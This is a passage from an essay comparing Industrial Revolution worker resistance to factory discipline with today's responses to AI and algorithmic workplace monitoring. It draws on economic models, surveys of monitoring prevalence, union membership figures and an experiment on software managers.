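Acemoglu and Johnson begin with David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, who told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he revised this view in a new chapter of his main book, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think the power loom probably changed his mind. Many spinners who lost their work to machines had taken up weaving, but weavers displaced by the power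 loom had no growing trade to move into.

Wages depend on what one more worker would add, which can differ from what the average worker produces. A boy minding two power looms made up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, but a second boy at the same two looms would have added almost nothing. A machine can therefore raise output per worker without giving employers a reason to hire more people or pay them better. Workers gain if the industry grows fast enough to need them for other tasks, or if new kinds of work appear, which did not happen widely in Britain until after about 1850.

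Acemoglu and Johnson take the rest of their argument from Thompson, who thought the factory also shifted power to owners, because workers lost much of their say over pay once owners controlled the machines and the hours. Acemoglu and Johnson expect widespread AI surveillance to do the same, leaving workers with a smaller share of whatever AI adds to output. They don't think this is inevitable, since employers could have run factories with shorter hours and better conditions.

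*A model of power-biased technological change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) describes one way that monitoring could weaken workers. In the model, employers pay an efficiency wage, which is extra pay that makes people afraid of losing their jobs. Suppose that slacking is worth $20 to a worker and a supervisor catches one slacker in ten. Losing the job must then cost the worker at least $200 to deter slacking. If software catches one in two, $40 is enough, and the employer can pay less. Skott and Guy conclude that closer monitoring of low-skilled workers may increase wage inequality, make their work harder and put more of them out of a job.

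Many labour historians have argued that call centres and warehouses copied the factory, with technology setting the pace and managers checking workers against targets. Moritz Altenried extends the claim to video games and social media in *The Digital Factory* (2022), which is based on seven years of fieldwork. He thinks digital technology has spread the factory's methods far beyond the factory.

In *Old Wine in New Bottles, or Novel Challenges?*, a review of the book, Akgöz (2024) accepts much of this but warns against overgeneralising. The workers Altenried studied were in very different positions. In Berlin, staff at a Chinese-owned games company had a works council, which is rare in that industry, and Akgöz traces such councils to the advances German workers made after 1918. She also notes that planters and colonial employers used minute division of labour, and even the stopwatch, on unfree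 workers long before European factories did. The same method of control can therefore meet quite different resistance in different workplaces. Akgöz leaves open how far today's protests continue earlier ones.

Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue in *The Past and Future of Work* that the Industrial Revolution may be the only past event large enough to compare with what AI could do to work. An economist in 1750 with excellent data on recent decades could not have predicted the century that followed, and a forecaster who studies only the past fifty years may now make the same mistake. The Industrial Revolution is also similar in kind, because its machines replaced muscle and dexterity across many trades, and AI developers aim to replace human thinking.

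Schneider and Vipond's argument is about machines that take over jobs, so it supports the comparison with monitoring less directly. Employers have found new ways to measure work several times since 1850, and the stopwatch and the electronic logbook are closer to AI monitoring than the spinning mule is. Schneider and Vipond also say that anyone who uses a precedent must understand how its circumstances differed from the present.

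### Workers already live by the clock

Many early factory workers came from trades in which people chose their own hours. Most people today have never worked that way, and many already have a machine recording what they do. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) uses a July 2024 YouGov survey of 1,273 American workers. In the survey, 68.5 per cent reported some form of electronic monitoring, 36.8 per cent said their employer tracked their productivity, and 33.9 per cent said software set their schedules at least some of the time. These figures reflect what workers believe and could be too high or too low, because most American employers do not have to say what they monitor.

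Resistance to timed work itself is therefore much less likely. Few employees now claim a right to start the week on Wednesday, but they may still object to how closely an employer times their work, as the moulders did at Watertown.

The difference is smaller for people such as doctors and programmers, who keep regular hours but have largely decided how to spend them. Software that scores each consultation or each hour at the keyboard takes away some of that freedom, so they may react more like the potters than like warehouse workers who have always had targets.

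How much there is for workers to resist also depends on what the employer tracks. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) compared ten kinds of digital oversight in the European Union. Workers tracked by cameras, wearable sensors or GPS had less autonomy, more intense work and less flexible hours. Monitoring computer activity had weak or no links with job quality. Employers may put cameras where the work is already hard, so the study can't prove that tracking made the jobs worse.

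### Employers may need fewer people

Cotton employers were hiring. Acemoglu and Johnson count 168,000 factory workers and handloom weavers in the industry in 1788 and 366,000 in 1820. Their count leaves out the people who spun at home and lost their work to the mills. Schneider and Vipond note that hand spinning had employed up to a fifth of Britain's women and children. But people who got mill jobs worked in an expanding industry, so a mill spinner could often find another job, and a strike could cost the owner sales.

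AI may instead reduce the demand for the people it monitors. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have estimated that it could affect as many as 40 per cent of all jobs, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. The affected jobs will not necessarily disappear, and nobody seems to have measured the change in demand for monitored workers. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave people with few economic roles. Johnson is more hopeful and thinks AI could let people without a degree do more skilled work, as nurse practitioners have taken over some of doctors' work.

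If demand does fall, workers will have more reason to resist and less power to do so. A strike threat is weaker when the employer already plans to automate the job. New jobs elsewhere may not go to the people who lost theirs. Mechanisation in British bootmaking eliminated about 150,000 jobs and created 142,000, but Vipond found that the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs.

Employers may also use monitoring data to train AI to replace the workers they monitor, which gives those workers a reason to hide how they do their best work. Mill workers had no close equivalent of this worry.

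### Working from home is no longer an escape

In 1820 Britain's handloom weavers still outnumbered its cotton factory workers by almost two to one. Their pay collapsed, but no overlooker watched them.

Their closest successors are people who work from home through online platforms, such as software developers, online teachers and people who do small paid tasks. They are among the most closely watched workers in Europe. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey in which most of them worked under extensive software surveillance. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports that three-quarters had their time tracked constantly, two-thirds had their communications monitored and half had their screens watched.

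A better-paid job may not let workers escape monitoring either. In the American survey, Hertel-Fernandez found similar rates of monitoring at every level of weekly earnings. Monitoring was less common than average in construction, education, farming and the arts, but few warehouse workers can easily become teachers.

Quitting is therefore less useful for avoiding monitoring altogether, although a worker may still find an employer who monitors less harshly. Quitting is also safer than it was in 1823, when leaving before the end of a contract could mean three months' hard labour. People who can't escape monitoring by changing jobs have more reason to stay and cheat the system, or to press for a contract or law that limits monitoring.

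### Workers can vote and join unions

Until 1824 British workers who joined together to raise wages risked prison, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. Both restrictions have gone, but most employees do not belong to a union. The table shows the percentage of employees who were union members in 2025, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026).

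| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Private sector | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Transport and warehousing or storage | 13.6 | 33.2 |

In 1983, 20.1 per cent of American workers belonged to a union. Membership is now 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services and 0.8 per cent in finance, so almost nobody in those sectors has a union that could call a strike over monitoring software. British unions have more influence than their membership suggests, because employers use collective agreements to set pay for 39.9 per cent of jobs, though for only 19.5 per cent in the private sector.

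Because workers can now vote, legislation is a more likely form of resistance than it was for mill hands, and a quicker one. California's legislature passed a law on automated decisions within a year of the governor vetoing a broader bill. Strikes are legal but unlikely where unions are weak.

Monitoring can also make it harder to form a union. According to surveys of union organisers cited by Hertel-Fernandez, employers used electronic surveillance in 14 per cent of American union elections in 1999–2003 and 32 per cent in 2016–2021. Mill owners wrote to one another about troublemakers, but they could not search their workers' messages.

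Worker representatives, where they exist, seldom keep monitoring out. *Contested Transparency*, by Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, examined more than 21,000 European workplaces and found more digital monitoring in those with employee representatives. Large firms are more likely to have both, but the paper also reports that representation itself increases monitoring. One possible reason is that people accept a system more readily when someone they elected helped set its terms. The American clothing workers accepted production standards in the same way.

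### Software costs less than an overlooker and is harder to see

John Marshall put at least two overlookers in each room of his flax mill. Everyone could see them, and he had to pay their wages. Extending monitoring software to another worker costs much less. Hertel-Fernandez reports a Gartner estimate that the share of large businesses monitoring their staff electronically had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60 per cent. Consultancies rarely explain their methods, so the figure is approximate.

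Monitoring now costs less, so employers can use it in jobs where close supervision would not have paid before. Clark found that strict rules were worth the extra wages only in mills with expensive machinery, but employers can now also watch a clerk whose most expensive equipment may be a laptop. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* argues that some companies monitor workers for a sense of control, or because the tools are cheap and easy to find. More workers therefore have monitoring to resist, and they may also win more easily, because a company that gains little from monitoring has little reason to keep it.

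Workers cannot resist monitoring if they do not notice it, and even when they know about it, they may not blame anyone. The Todmorden strikers could direct their anger at the man who ran the engine ten minutes too long, whereas a monitoring score seems to come from nobody in particular.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested how people react when software judges them. They hired 382 Minecraft players to make an iron pickaxe in the video game, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated each player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Some players had a human manager, and others had one of two AI systems.

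| Manager | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled player | 29 cents | |
| A skilled player advised by software | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Software applying rules set by people | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| Software trained on viewers' ratings of play | 11 cents | Both lower |

The players had rated their own skill beforehand, and by those ratings they would have earned about 28 cents a round. The rule-based software paid them 10 cents less, and they kept working without feeling cheated. Under a human manager, players thought a rating was unfair when it was lower than their own, but they reacted much less strongly when the low rating came from the rule-based software. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see software as impartial and so do not take a low score as an insult.

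The result depends on the system, since the harsher software made players feel unfairly treated. The players were mostly men in their twenties who worked for about forty minutes and could not talk to one another, whereas employees in a real workplace would compare their pay. Every player could see the manager as a character in the game, so the experiment does not test hidden monitoring.

It also conflicts with Schlund and Zitek's experiments, in which students complained more about an AI than about a human. But those students were thinking up ideas. The pickaxe players could see their own progress, so a rating by rule may have seemed more reasonable to them. People probably tolerate software best when it counts something they would count themselves.

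Managers may not understand the scores either. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports on a survey of managers for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The managers said that algorithmic tools often improved their decisions, but they also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the tools and that the tools' logic was hard to follow. A mill hand who thought a fine was unfair at least knew who had imposed it. An employee with a low score may complain to a manager who can't explain it, which makes a formal right of appeal more important than it was in a mill.

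### Many monitored workers never meet

Mill hands worked within sight of one another, and Wedgwood's potters showed that people who work together can walk out together without a union. Warehouse workers still share a workplace, but truckers, platform workers and many office staff do not.

British figures suggest that a shared workplace helps people organise. The Department for Business and Trade reports that in 2025, 28.1 per cent of employees in workplaces with at least 50 staff were union members, compared with 15.2 per cent in smaller ones. The larger workplaces were also twice as likely to have a union presence. Part of the gap must come from large public employers such as hospitals, where unions are strong for other reasons.

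Dispersed workers are less likely to strike, but they still help each other. The Midlands knitters worked in scattered villages but still organised attacks on knitting frames across three counties. Freelancers and couriers today trade advice online about dealing with platforms, which helps them cope but does not stop the platform's work.

### Adults do most of the work

Children and adolescents made up 40 to 45 per cent of cotton workers in the 1830s. In the United States today, 13 per cent of employees are aged 16 to 24, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and some of those are adults. Employers who introduce monitoring therefore mostly impose it on people who can compare it with an earlier job. Adults can also complain, vote and leave, which makes early resistance more likely than it was in mills where many of the workers were children.

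Campaigners against AI monitoring lack an advantage that factory reformers had. Parliament limited children's hours because nobody could claim that a nine-year-old had freely agreed to them, whereas an employer can tell an adult that he accepted the monitoring when he took the job. Opponents of a new law can still raise this objection, though lawmakers no longer treat it as decisive, since the European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work for adults too.

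Galbi argued that mills became easier to run once their adult workers had grown up in them. Something similar could happen as people who have been scored since their first job replace colleagues who remember working without scores. Younger employees are also less likely to belong to a union that could tell them what work was like before scoring. In the United States, 4.7 per cent of employees aged 16 to 24 are union members, compared with 12.6 per cent of those aged 45 to 54.

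### Nobody can smash a remote service

A Luddite could stop a knitting frame and cost its owner money by breaking it, but a warehouse worker who breaks a scanner gets another one, and the records are on a computer elsewhere. Workers also often need the device that monitors them to do their job. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 52.1 per cent of those who regularly used a phone, tablet or computer for work said that their employer monitored how they used it. A clerk who disables the computer can't work, but workers can still cover a camera, and 44.6 per cent of all workers reported cameras at work.

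Workers sabotage AI monitoring by feeding it false data instead of breaking it. Akgöz cites research on workers who use the employer's technology against the controls, and on others who collect and combine data themselves to support their case. False data is harder to notice than a broken frame and puts much less pressure on the employer, who may not find out for months.

The purpose of machine-breaking may transfer better than the method. Schneider and Vipond support the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari's argument that machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that removed skill and required factory discipline. The Luddites' letters mention skill and prices much more than discipline, so he is probably right only about skill. Workers can now steer technology legally. For example, a union can win a ban on driver-facing cameras that leaves the employer free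 to use GPS.

### Do monitored workers earn more?

Clark's explanation of why mill hands accepted discipline depends on their wages, which were about 17 per cent higher per piece than those of people who did the same work without the discipline. If monitored workers today earned a similar premium, we could expect many of them to accept monitoring too. Nobody seems to have compared the pay of monitored and unmonitored people in the same job.

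In the online experiments of *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, workers on Mechanical Turk wanted an extra $1.80 an hour on average to accept monitoring, about 37.5 per cent of their hourly earnings. Workers on Prolific, a similar website, wanted $1.60, or 28.6 per cent. These figures show what workers ask for, but an employer only has to pay enough to fill the job.

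Offering workers more information or control did little to lower the pay they wanted in return for being monitored. Telling them what the employer would collect made them more willing to accept monitoring, but only when the employer collected little. Under heavy monitoring, letting them remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their privacy concerns. Women were more willing than men to accept monitored jobs, partly because they were more likely to think the record would protect their pay.

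Hertel-Fernandez's survey gives no sign that monitored workers are better paid, but it is a poor test of whether workers get extra pay for being monitored, because it compares people in different jobs. A lawyer whose firm logs her computer use would raise the monitored group's average pay whether or not she earned anything extra for being monitored.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring can lower pay. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes "surveillance pay", the use of monitoring data to set wages. A Lyft driver named Nicole used to stop work when she had earned $200. Within two months her daily earnings had dropped by as much as $50, and over the following year her Saturday earnings fell by another $50, although she kept a high driver score. More drivers or fewer passengers could also explain this, and one person's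 earnings aren't enough to identify the cause. But Skott and Guy's model would lead us to expect such a drop, as well as the lower pay in the pickaxe experiment, where players kept working for less.

Without a wage premium, Clark's reason for expecting workers to accept the rules does not apply. Workers might still put up with monitoring because they have no better job to go to, but in that case they would probably resist again when employers were short of staff.

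### Can one country's history support a forecast?

Britain industrialised first, and its laws, religion and long war with France all affected what workers did. Another country with the same machines might have seen different resistance. Schneider and Vipond similarly criticise research on the future of work for mostly covering one country at a time.

A recent European comparison strengthens this objection. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that some combinations of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. The harm was almost entirely in central and eastern member states, while the effects in western Europe were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to western labour market institutions. British mill hands in 1820 had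 almost none of these protections, so their history is probably a better guide to an American warehouse without a union than to a German one with a works council.

The best reply is that a mechanism can transfer even when the circumstances do not. Workers hold back when they expect the employer to use their best effort against them. London hatters, Manchester spinners and Taylor's machinists in Philadelphia all did this, and so did the Americans who chose to share less expertise after learning that employers could train AI on it. These cases come from two countries and two centuries, and the work was measured in very different ways, so British law or the cotton trade can't explain the pattern.

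Dates and durations transfer much less well. The sixty-two years between Arkwright's mill and the first government inspectors depended on who could vote in Britain at the time, so they are a poor guide to how long a modern legislature will take to act.

The effect of a mechanism also depends on conditions. The Manchester spinners produced more once their employers had accepted a printed list of piece rates. A driver whose pay formula can change overnight has no such list to trust, so we would expect the same mechanism to make him hold back.
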